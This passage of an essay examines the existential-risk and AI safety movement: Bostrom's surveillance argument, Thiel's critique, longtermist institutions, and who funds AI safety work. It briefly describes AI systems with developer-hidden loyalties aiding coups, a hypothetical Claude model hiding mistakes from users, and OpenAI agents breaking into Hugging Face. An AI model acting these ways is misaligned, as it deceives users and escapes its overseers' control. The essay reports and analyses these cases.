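The best-known argument for extraordinary powers compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom writes that most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

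Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only glass, metal and a battery. A ban on nuclear physics would have failed, because somebody would have leaked the secret or rediscovered it. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass, raided homes and paid informants, but many more cities would probably still have been destroyed.

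The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. If technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He gives this condition three features:

1. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are illegal and that almost everyone opposes.
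2. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
3. People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that last group, which would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A person who cares only about people alive today therefore has plenty of reason to fear a bomb that anyone can make in a kitchen, so the argument does not depend on longtermism.

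Bostrom considers several milder remedies and finds each too weak to work in general. Scientists could keep a discovery secret, but others would make it again. Governments could restrict dangerous materials, but not if every household already has them. Even halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the danger from such weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a handful of people could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

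This leaves two general remedies. One is preventive policing, which Bostrom illustrates with a "High-tech Panopticon" where everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers that check for suspicious behaviour. If they detect any, an officer watches the feed and can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that constantly monitoring everyone in the world would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1 per cent of world economic output.

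The other remedy is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. States would need it if, for example, a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligence could create a similar problem, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead. Some dangers would require both remedies. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, Bostrom writes, a state that protected its citizens' privacy by refusing to monitor them would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates.

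He presents this argument as one consideration among many. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He also declines to say whether the benefits of surveillance and world government would outweigh the harm. He warns that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, that a majority could use it to suppress unpopular ways of life, and that a world government with a bad ideology might never fall. He suggests starting with limited measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories.

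Critics such as Cremer and Kemp fear that governments would take the powers and ignore the warnings. Bostrom's argument about timing gives them good reason to. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a black ball might leave only hours or days to respond, so he considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system. But he also writes that a greater risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. He adds that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become able to impose a solution on everyone else.

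The usual limits on emergency power would not work well in such a world. Governments should give up their special powers when a crisis ends, but this crisis might never end, because people cannot forget how to make an easy bomb and there may never be a defence against it. Majority support would not solve the problem either. Bostrom expects that after several cities had been destroyed, voters would back a policy that locked up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He may be right, but the policy would still violate the rights of the innocent. Constant surveillance might also turn some peaceful people into enemies of the state.

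A liberal who rejects every such measure has to explain what she would do if people could make powerful bombs in their kitchens. But they can't, and Bostrom says his argument is only as strong as the hypothesis is likely. AI is also easier to monitor than his bomb, at least for now, because developers train the most capable systems in enormous data centres, which inspectors can find without monitoring people's homes. If people could build dangerous AI on ordinary computers, the two cases would be much more alike.

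### Thiel and the world state

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks that fear of catastrophe is the greater danger. In a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, the host read him a sentence in which Bostrom calls for "effective global governance". According to the transcript in The Singju Post, Thiel said that the old anti-nuclear slogan "one world or none" was somehow the same as the religious choice between Antichrist and Armageddon.

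Thiel developed the idea in 2025. In a *New York Times* interview quoted by Matthew d'Ancona, he said that "the default political solution" to existential risks is "one-world governance", and that an Antichrist would come to power by stoking fear of such risks. That autumn he gave four private lectures in San Francisco, which AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) describes as mixing religious belief with warnings against regulating technology. Reason (2025) quotes him as calling the Antichrist of this century "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He counted Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg among the Antichrist's "legionnaires".

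The argument also works without the theology. People who fear a worldwide disaster want a worldwide solution, and only a world state can enforce one. Nobody could flee such a state and no rival could defeat it, so it might stay in power forever. The first part of the argument has some historical support. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), which Reason's article mentions, the economist Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew during emergencies and never shrank all the way back.

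Bostrom also fears a permanent world dictatorship, but he and Thiel disagree about what makes one likely. Thiel is wrong to say that Bostrom wants to stop science, because Bostrom argued that surveillance and global governance would make it safe for science to continue. Thiel's description fits Yudkowsky a little better, but Yudkowsky wants to ban only one line of research.

Thiel's argument also leaves out treaties between independent governments. Bostrom thinks these treaties and other nonproliferation efforts are part of the reason only nine states have nuclear weapons. Thiel could reply that the treaties have not removed the danger of nuclear war, and Bostrom would agree, but countries can still limit a technology without creating a world state.

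A tyrant would not need a world state. Ross Douthat, who interviewed Thiel for the *New York Times*, suggested to him that an Antichrist might find Palantir's surveillance technology useful. Fortune (2026) criticizes Thiel for turning a policy disagreement into a cosmic one, which makes compromise harder. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (2025) defends transhumanism against Thiel but shares his worry about "the one-world totalitarian state".

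### Representing people who don't exist yet

According to the Global Priorities Institute, Greaves and MacAskill defend two versions of strong longtermism, one about which actions have the best results and one about what people ought to do. The second could conflict with democracy. If there are 100 trillion expected future people, there are about 12,000 of them for each person alive, so even a unanimous vote would express the wishes of a tiny minority of all present and future people. If everyone counts equally and their interests add up, a small gain for each future person can outweigh a heavy loss for every living citizen.

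Many people reject adding up benefits across different people. Some philosophers think, for example, that a doctor should save one patient's life rather than cure any number of mild headaches. Heikkinen shows that such views conflict with strong longtermism, including in cases that involve risk. The conflict comes from a principle that Greaves and MacAskill rely on, roughly that people ought to do something close to the best when enough value is at stake. Heikkinen thinks strong longtermists should argue against these views rather than try to accommodate them.

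Floris (2026) instead questions whether future people should count equally, arguing that people in the distant future have rights now, but weaker ones than living people. This view rules out strong longtermism but allows a moderate version. Another difficulty is that most of the future people in the calculation will exist only if people today make certain choices, and many citizens do not think that a person who never exists has lost anything.

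The critics still have to answer the fair complaint that democracy gives no vote to people who will live with today's decisions. Schmidt, in *The Freedom of Future People*, argues that liberals can accept some limits on present freedom for the sake of future freedom, for instance to slow climate change. He does not expect this to require extreme sacrifices, because the policies that keep people free now mostly help later generations too.

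*Longtermist Institutional Reform*, by John and MacAskill, proposes institutions that would give future people a voice, including three modest ones. Independent government research offices would report on long-term trends, as the Office of Technology Assessment did for the American Congress in about 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. Legislators would have to publish the expected long-term effects of their bills, much as developers already do for environmental effects. A permanent citizens' assembly of 50 to 250 people, chosen by lot and paid like legislators, would advise the government for about two years at a time. Its advice would not be binding, but John and MacAskill hope that governments would find it hard to ignore.

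The fourth proposal, which is far more ambitious, is a legislature with one house for the interests of people alive today and an upper house for those of everyone who comes later. Bills would need to pass both, and a constitution would protect the basic rights of present and future people. Ordinary citizens chosen by lot would sit in the upper house, perhaps with some experts. Their pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later.

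John and MacAskill call this proposal speculative and expect it to take decades or centuries. It would also give future people much less power than seems proportionate to their numbers, since 12,000 of them for each living person would get a veto, not 12,000 votes. But a veto is a lot of power for members whom nobody elected. They would speak for constituents who can't contradict them, so they would in effect vote on their own forecasts and values. They would also help set the targets that later officials use to decide their pensions, which gives them a reason to choose easy ones.

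Past attempts suggest that elected representatives won't tolerate giving much power to offices that represent future people. John and MacAskill mention commissioners for future generations in Israel and Hungary, which lasted about five and four years respectively, and conclude that offices with strong powers are too partisan to survive a change of government. John later proposed citizens' assemblies of young people, who would answer for their decisions afterwards, in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*. These assemblies would at least represent people who already exist and can object.

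### The field's case for democracy

Members of the existential-risk network argue that they are protecting democracy. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill warns that a group with control of advanced AI could make its own values permanent. A society able to do this in 1700 might have kept slavery forever. He wants a world in which different societies try out different ways of living and people can change their minds. Elections serve that aim because they let citizens correct mistakes. He recognises a paradox, since people might have to make a few institutions permanent to stop anyone from making everything permanent.

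*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group might use AI to take over a country. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. If AI could do their work, that protection would disappear. The paper warns of systems built to obey one leader, systems with loyalties that a developer has hidden in them, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. It recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and share access among institutions that can restrain one another.

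This work is hard to reconcile with the charge that the network is indifferent to democracy. It concerns company executives and presidents as much as rogue machines, and a form of tyranny that could arise without a world government. But a president could use the fear of a coup as an excuse to put his own allies in charge of the AI companies. Dividing control among several institutions makes that harder.

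Some developers have also asked the public what rules AI should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own principles, and the company trained an experimental model on the public's version. It later added one principle based on this work, about disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models. The participants had some influence, but Anthropic chose the question and decided what to do with the answers.

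In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who used to run the White House science office, criticised such arrangements more generally. They noted that AI companies were said to be investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They did not think technical work alone could make AI safe, and called for a "sociotechnical approach", which also studies the institutions and people around a system. A chatbot that follows its developer's instructions perfectly may still harm people who had no say in those instructions.

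The same question came up at a workshop that Lazar co-organised. A report from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society notes that community groups are missing from much AI safety work. A single survey of 1,000 people does not give the public the power to keep challenging the rules for an AI system, and the report raises the question of how people might do so, as citizens challenge a constitution through lawsuits or civil disobedience.

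Others think widening the subject makes it useless. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, says preventing extinction is obviously different from checking how many women in headscarves appear when someone asks for a picture of a car mechanic. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) takes the opposite view and recommends judging all work against harm from AI on its merits, whether it concerns extinction, bias or privacy. Solana is right that these are different problems, but somebody has to decide how much attention each gets, and Lazar and Nelson have good reason to object if AI companies make that decision alone.

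### What AI safety groups have asked for

The network's main organisations do not campaign for neck-worn cameras or a legislature for future generations. The 2023 pause letter called for a temporary halt, and a later open letter opposed building superintelligence without public support. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics, even where longtermism would favour spending more. They see both moral and practical objections to imposing a strong longtermist policy against citizens' wishes.

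Activists have also rejected the idea that high stakes justify violence. After an attack linked to a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on its public chat server, the campaign group PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns" all violence and intimidation, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

MIRI's proposals come closest to what the critics fear. In 2025 its researchers drafted an international agreement that would limit the computing power used to train AI, require monitoring of large groups of AI chips and restrict some research. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A worldwide ban of this kind would need strong enforcement and would take away a freedom researchers now have.

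An agreement to halt AI development would not have to be undemocratic. Legislatures could ratify it, courts could review inspections, and voters could elect a government that would withdraw. A ban that a few leaders imposed by decree would be much less democratic, even with the same technical rules. The agreement would also have to settle who decides when researchers have solved alignment and the halt can end.

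## Who funds AI safety work

Gleiberman and other critics argue that a few rich donors have spread longtermist ideas. Anyone can check part of this claim, because Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, publishes most of its grants, including who received the money and what it was for. It is harder to establish whether the money changed anyone's conclusions.

### From a Facebook fortune to a Berkeley researcher

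In September 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) recommended a three-year grant of $28,675,000 to FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. According to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, FAR.AI was to use the money to expand its technical research team, start an internship and fellowship programme, and build a governance team.

Coefficient "recommended" the grant because it is mainly an adviser. Its staff look for promising organisations, investigate them and recommend grants, which donors then pay for. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give away his Facebook fortune, so the money for FAR.AI probably came from that fortune. In 2025 Coefficient directed more than $1 billion, of which just over $200 million came from other donors, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

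FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in new commitments for that year and listed several principal supporters, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). If the total was only slightly above $30 million, the September grant made up about 95 per cent of it. A long list of supporters can make an organisation look much less dependent on one of them than it is.

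FAR.AI also funds other researchers, using a separate $12 million from Coefficient that Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* dates to June 2024. One recipient is Nicholas Tomlin of the University of California, Berkeley, who works on explaining the decisions of AI systems that outplay humans at games such as chess and Go. FAR.AI says on its *Grantmaking* page that it doesn't have enough staff to assess open applications, so it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record.

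Moskovitz and Tuna decided that AI was a cause worth funding, Coefficient's staff picked FAR.AI, and FAR.AI decided whose nominations to trust. These choices affected which researchers could afford to work on AI safety, and on which topics, even though none of these people had to tell Tomlin what to conclude.

### One funder's share

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has grown quickly. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting organisations so that the field grows). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

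The grants have become larger too. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and its staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Approval is faster as well. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator who proposes it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for a new institute 12 days after first talking to the staff. Coefficient has good reason to hurry if it is right that AI may soon transform the world, but the faster process also means that very few people decide on each of these large sums.

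| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, without biosecurity |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $350 million | Mostly gifts it recommends to wealthy donors; the 2026 figure doubles the first half-year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million | Jaan Tallinn's money, most of it for reducing extinction risk from AI |
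| OpenAI Foundation | None | About $250 million | A rough estimate for "AI resilience", which also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and effects on young people |
| Future of Life Institute | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Its own campaigns as well as grants, largely from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency |
| Governments | No overall total | No overall total | Britain started its AI safety taskforce in 2023 with £100 million |
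| AI companies | No overall total | No overall total | Salaries and computing for their own safety teams |

Coefficient's share of funding depends on what counts as the field. If it means grants from foundations and other donors, Coefficient supplied about 69 per cent in 2025, or $351 million of $506 million. Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, together gave about $125 million, and several smaller funds gave roughly $30 million. Coefficient's true share may be a little different, because some funds pass on one another's money and the Future of Life Institute's grants are missing.

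Coefficient's share is smaller if the field includes everyone paid to make AI safe, wherever they work. Nobody has a reliable total, but about $196 million of spending by companies and governments would bring Coefficient's share down to half, and the companies almost certainly spend more than that. That sum would pay for only 196 researchers at $1 million each, and Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that safety staff at big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year. If companies and governments spent $1 billion, Coefficient's share would be about 23 per cent.

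The criticism that one donor dominates AI safety is therefore right about independent organisations but probably wrong about the field as a whole. Coefficient's lead among donors may also shrink. If funders carry out their 2026 plans, its share of donated money will fall to about 56 per cent, even though its own spending will nearly triple, because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are also expanding.

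### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety groups have already had one large donor fail, the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the fund in February 2022 to support longtermist projects, and within months it had committed about $160 million. By then, according to Longterm Wiki, effective altruists had raised hundreds of millions of dollars from technology and cryptocurrency billionaires for their various causes and had pledges of billions more.

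FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, the day after the fund's staff resigned. Some organisations never got money they had been counting on, and others worried about having to return money they had already received. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on one funder (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). They have had little opportunity to apply that lesson in AI safety. If Moskovitz and Tuna had stopped giving in 2025, the other donors would have had to more than triple their own giving to replace the lost funding.

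### Does AI get more than global health?

In November 2026, two apparently contradictory accounts of effective altruist spending appeared. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argued that AI safety had come to dominate the movement. Using a database of grants, he counted roughly $840 million that Coefficient gave in 2025, of which nearly $490 million (58 per cent) went to long-term and existential risk and about $150 million (18 per cent) to global health and development.

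Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health and development had for many years received "much more money than AI" (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). He agreed that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but said it would be false to equate effective altruism with it.

Both can be right, because Davis counted one funder's grants in one year and Robinson was talking about the whole movement over many years. Many effective altruists give to malaria charities on GiveWell's advice, and most of that money never passes through Coefficient. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired many effective altruists, writes in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026) that donors have directed $1.4 billion to charities assessed by evaluators such as GiveWell.

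Davis's count has gaps, but they don't make Robinson's claim true of Coefficient. The database omits at least $160 million of the more than $1 billion Coefficient directed that year. Even if all $160 million went to global health, the health total would be $310 million, well below the $490 million for long-term risk. Long-term risk includes pandemics as well as AI, but Coefficient's own figure for AI alone, $351 million, is still larger than $310 million.

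Robinson's claim may also be going out of date. Pollard reports that Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026. Coefficient may pay that out over several years, whereas it expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI in 2026 alone. To show that health still comes first, Robinson would need 2026 totals from all the movement's donors. The long record shows what effective altruists have done with their money, but recent grants are better evidence of what they now think is most urgent.

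### Anthropic's shares

Much larger sums may be coming. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three ways part of this wealth could reach charities.

Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, or 5 per cent of its stock, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it owns. At $87.64, the closing price on 23 November, the shares were worth about $74 billion. The board may add another 2 per cent of the company each time its value rises 50 per cent above a set baseline. Anthropic has not said when the fund will start giving money away. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving.

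About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a program to donate their shares. The company adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee donates, and one for each that a newer employee donates. A longer-serving employee who gives 1,000 shares therefore produces a donation of 4,000, worth about $350,000 at a closing price of roughly $87.50 a share. TechCrunch, which Canelakes cites, estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock and that the company will add roughly $53 billion, at a price of $95 a share.

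Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their personal holdings, which would come to $112 billion at the offering price. In its filing for the share sale, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Their value also changes with the market. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the latest private price to value the founders' holdings at about $99 billion and the pledges at nearly $80 billion, so the pledges' estimated value rose by more than $30 billion within a month.

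Torres, who calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization", expects the movement to receive billions, and it might. A tenth of the founders' pledge, spread over ten years, would give AI safety about $1.1 billion a year, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. But the first gifts don't fit the prediction very well. Anthropic has promised $50 million for non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first recipients included a food bank, a winter shelter and the firefighters' toy programme. It has committed another $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. Singer told the Associated Press that he hoped a great deal of money would go to fighting extreme poverty.

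Charities will have to wait for money from Anthropic shares. Most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days after the offering, and the founders may have to wait a year. Employees can also give through donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants later and have no minimum annual payout.

### When safety groups hold AI shares

Anthropic employees are donating shares rather than cash, so some groups that evaluate the company may end up owning part of it. For example, an employee might give $10 million in shares to a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the non-profit might keep them in the hope that the price will rise. If its researchers later found that the newest Claude model hides mistakes from its users, publishing the finding could lower the share price and, with it, the value of the non-profit's reserves.

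This could affect even honest researchers, who might check an embarrassing result more often than a reassuring one. Their non-profit could remove most of the difficulty by selling donated shares as soon as the law allows and announcing that it does so. It would still hope for further gifts, though, and this is probably the more serious problem. A 5 per cent fall in the share price would cost the non-profit $500,000, but offending a wealthy group of employees might cost it $10 million in gifts the following year.

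The OpenAI Foundation has a plainer conflict of interest. It appoints OpenAI's board and holds 26 per cent of the company, a stake that Olson valued at about $130 billion in October 2026. An organisation that takes the foundation's money to study AI safety depends on a funder whose wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value.

Coefficient has its own ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was one of the company's earliest investors and used to attend its board meetings as a non-voting observer. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake to a non-profit so that they would not profit personally, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit, so outsiders can't tell who benefits when the shares go up, or whether AI safety groups are among them.

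This is relevant to Redwood Research, a laboratory whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Coefficient's staff recently recommended giving Redwood more than $70 million over two years. Moskovitz and Tuna therefore invested early in Anthropic and provide much of the funding for researchers who investigate OpenAI, its main rival. Nothing suggests that this affected the findings, but a critical report on Anthropic would be a better test of Redwood's independence.

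People also move between funders, grantees and companies. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team studying how much was at stake in advanced AI. He left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he mentions that he showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. Berger disclosed in his annual letter that his wife had recently joined MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Coefficient has funded since 2019.

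This kind of disclosure is useful, and Berger deserves credit for it. It works less well in a field this small, because people may have trouble finding an adviser without such ties. Universities normally send grant applications to reviewers who have never worked with the applicant, but in AI safety the people best able to judge a proposal have often shared an employer with its author.

The same ties expose safety groups to a fall in the stock market. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next large increase in their funding to the AI companies' share sales. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth in AI. One person Chen consulted cited Claude's estimate of a 10 per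 cent chance of such a crash, but would have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be less valuable if AI had stalled.

### Too close to the industry?

The day after Anthropic priced its shares, the magazine AI Frontiers published an attack on effective altruism from within the debate about AI risk. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists have become too friendly with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should take the lead instead. Opponents in Silicon Valley usually make almost the reverse complaint, accusing effective altruists of trying to strangle the industry with regulation.

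Investors in AI companies do not always side with the industry. Moskovitz, the biggest funder of AI safety non-profits and an early investor in Anthropic, told the *New York Times* on the day of the share sale that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now distances himself from effective altruism, so the movement may have less influence over the company than Williams fears or its members once hoped.

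Williams could answer that donors' opinions matter less than what they fund. Grants for testing and aligning models help companies sell them, while a successful campaign for a ban would destroy the value of the companies' shares. On this view, effective altruists might sincerely want a slowdown and still fund mostly work that companies can accept. Assessing this would require knowing how much of Coefficient's $1 billion goes to groups that want to stop development of the most advanced AI, and how much to research that AI companies would welcome.

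Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian non-profit and attended the movement's New York conference in October 2026, gave AFP a more general reply, saying that effective altruism was "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". He meant that members interpret the shared values differently. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the movement as a single organisation, but a weaker one to a complaint about money, because a few people can decide which views get funded even if members hold a wide range of them.

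In Jacobin, Davis argues that AI safety funding mostly supports an insular subculture of researchers and activists around the technology industry, with its own conferences, think tanks and fellowships. Davis also thinks that AI safety no longer meets effective altruists' own criteria for a good cause, which are that a problem is neglected and that it is tractable, meaning that extra work is likely to help. Davis's reasons are that nobody has a reliable technical plan for safe AI, and that the field is not short of money when its best-known company is worth $1.5 trillion.

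The last point confuses investment in AI companies with donations to AI safety. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion because they expect it to make money by selling AI. Donors gave roughly $500 million for AI safety in 2025, about one three-thousandth of that valuation. The lack of a technical plan is a better argument against further research, but it could also be a reason to look harder for a plan or to stop building more powerful systems.

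Davis's claim that safety research often improves the product is better supported. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made chatbots much more useful and therefore easier to sell. This matters to donors who want to slow AI down, because a safety grant may speed it up instead.

The charge of insularity is partly true of any specialised field. Cancer charities, for example, fund cancer researchers, who attend one another's conferences. But a malaria charity gives nets to strangers, while AI safety fellowships often go to people who already know others in the movement, and the benefit to everyone else depends on research that may not succeed. Coefficient tried to reach beyond the usual circle with its grant to Tsimerman, who won mathematics' highest honour and is supposed to draw other leading mathematicians into the field.

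### Does funding change conclusions?

Funders can affect a field's conclusions without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that half of 10,000 qualified researchers think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and half do not. A foundation that worries about catastrophe hires 100 researchers from the first half. A journalist who surveys these 100 will find complete agreement, although they all held the same opinion before being paid. Their agreement results from how the foundation chose them, so it is not evidence about AI.

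There is good evidence that this kind of selection happens. MATS admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and it reports that more than 80 per cent of its former fellows now work full-time in AI safety and security. According to Coefficient Giving, they hold a sizeable share of the safety jobs at several of the largest AI companies and government institutes. Coefficient gave the programme its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of some Stanford students, and its first cohort had five fellows. People who doubt that AI is dangerous have little reason to apply, so the number of fellows is not independent evidence that their views are right, though they may be.

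Funders also influence which questions researchers study. In early 2025 Coefficient published a detailed list of technical AI safety research it wanted to support and invited applications. Its giving for that work more than tripled in a year, from $46 million to $157 million, and paid for over 200 grants in 2025. Some grantees would have done the same work anyway, but probably not all of them. Timnit Gebru (2022) had already made a stronger claim in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, writing that the movement's ideology was driving the research agenda in AI and creating a race to spread harmful systems. The figures fit the first part of her claim but don't establish the second, since companies have their own commercial reasons to race.

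Pressure, by contrast, occurs when someone who already has a job or a grant changes or hides a conclusion for fear of losing it. Cremer has reported that colleagues warned of such losses over *Democratising Risk*. Such testimony deserves to be taken seriously, but it can't show how common the problem is, and researchers who gave in to pressure would be the least likely to talk about it.

The staff at Coefficient say they are aware of the danger. Berger wrote that he wants to avoid the "trap of thinking we have all the answers" and treating grantees almost like subcontractors. He also wrote that Coefficient spreads its money across several approaches to AI. His history is some evidence that opinions in this circle respond to events. He spent years on global health and at first doubted that AI work was as important as his colleagues believed, but he changed his mind as AI systems kept improving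 faster than he had expected. A critic could point out that he moved towards his colleagues' opinion, but by 2026 many people with no connection to Coefficient had done the same.

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 offers a possible test of whether funding influences what AI safety researchers say. Dozens of people lost a longtermist funder in a single week, for reasons unrelated to their research. If the money had been keeping them from changing their opinions, some of them should have started to say different things about AI afterwards. Comparing what they published before and after the collapse would provide better evidence than anecdotes from either side, though it would probably understate the effect, because many of them hoped to get money from Open Philanthropy next.

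### Industry and foundation money in AI ethics

The clearest known case of an employer objecting to a researcher's conclusions comes from AI ethics. Gebru's paper on large language models criticised a technology Google was trying to sell, and her managers wanted the paper withdrawn or Google employees' names removed from it. Google says she then resigned, but she says it fired her. Nobody has produced an equally well-documented case of a foundation objecting to an AI safety grantee's conclusions in this way.

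Technology companies also fund much academic work. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. The professors may have remained independent, but the companies had more at stake in the research than a philanthropist usually does. A company selling face recognition can lose a contract if researchers find that it fails on dark skin, whereas Moskovitz would lose nothing, and might be relieved, if they found that AI is less dangerous than people feared.

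Foundation staff can still become attached to a cause they have spent ten years building. An officer who has recommended $100 million in grants for AI safety would find it awkward to conclude that the danger was imaginary, even if none of her own money was involved.

Foundations that support AI ethics also favor people who share their concerns. Gebru set up DAIR in 2021 with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. They would have been unlikely to fund a researcher who thought algorithmic discrimination was a minor problem. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, an initiative covering subjects such as democracy, work and education. That is about $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient alone committed to AI safety in 2025. But the ten donors have separate boards, so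 an ethics researcher who loses the support of one can still apply to the other nine.

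## How the field recruits, agrees and treats dissent

Funders can fill a field with people who already agree with them. Newcomers can also come to agree after they join, as they read the same books, take advice from the same people and learn which arguments their colleagues respect. Sociologists use the term "epistemic community" for a group whose members share values and ways of deciding what is true. Most sciences contain such groups. Heart specialists, for instance, broadly agree on what makes a good drug trial, and this benefits their patients. Critics of the existential-risk network object that its members set their own standards of proof, which few outsiders have tested, and then advise governments on matters that affect everyone.

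### Ahmed's study

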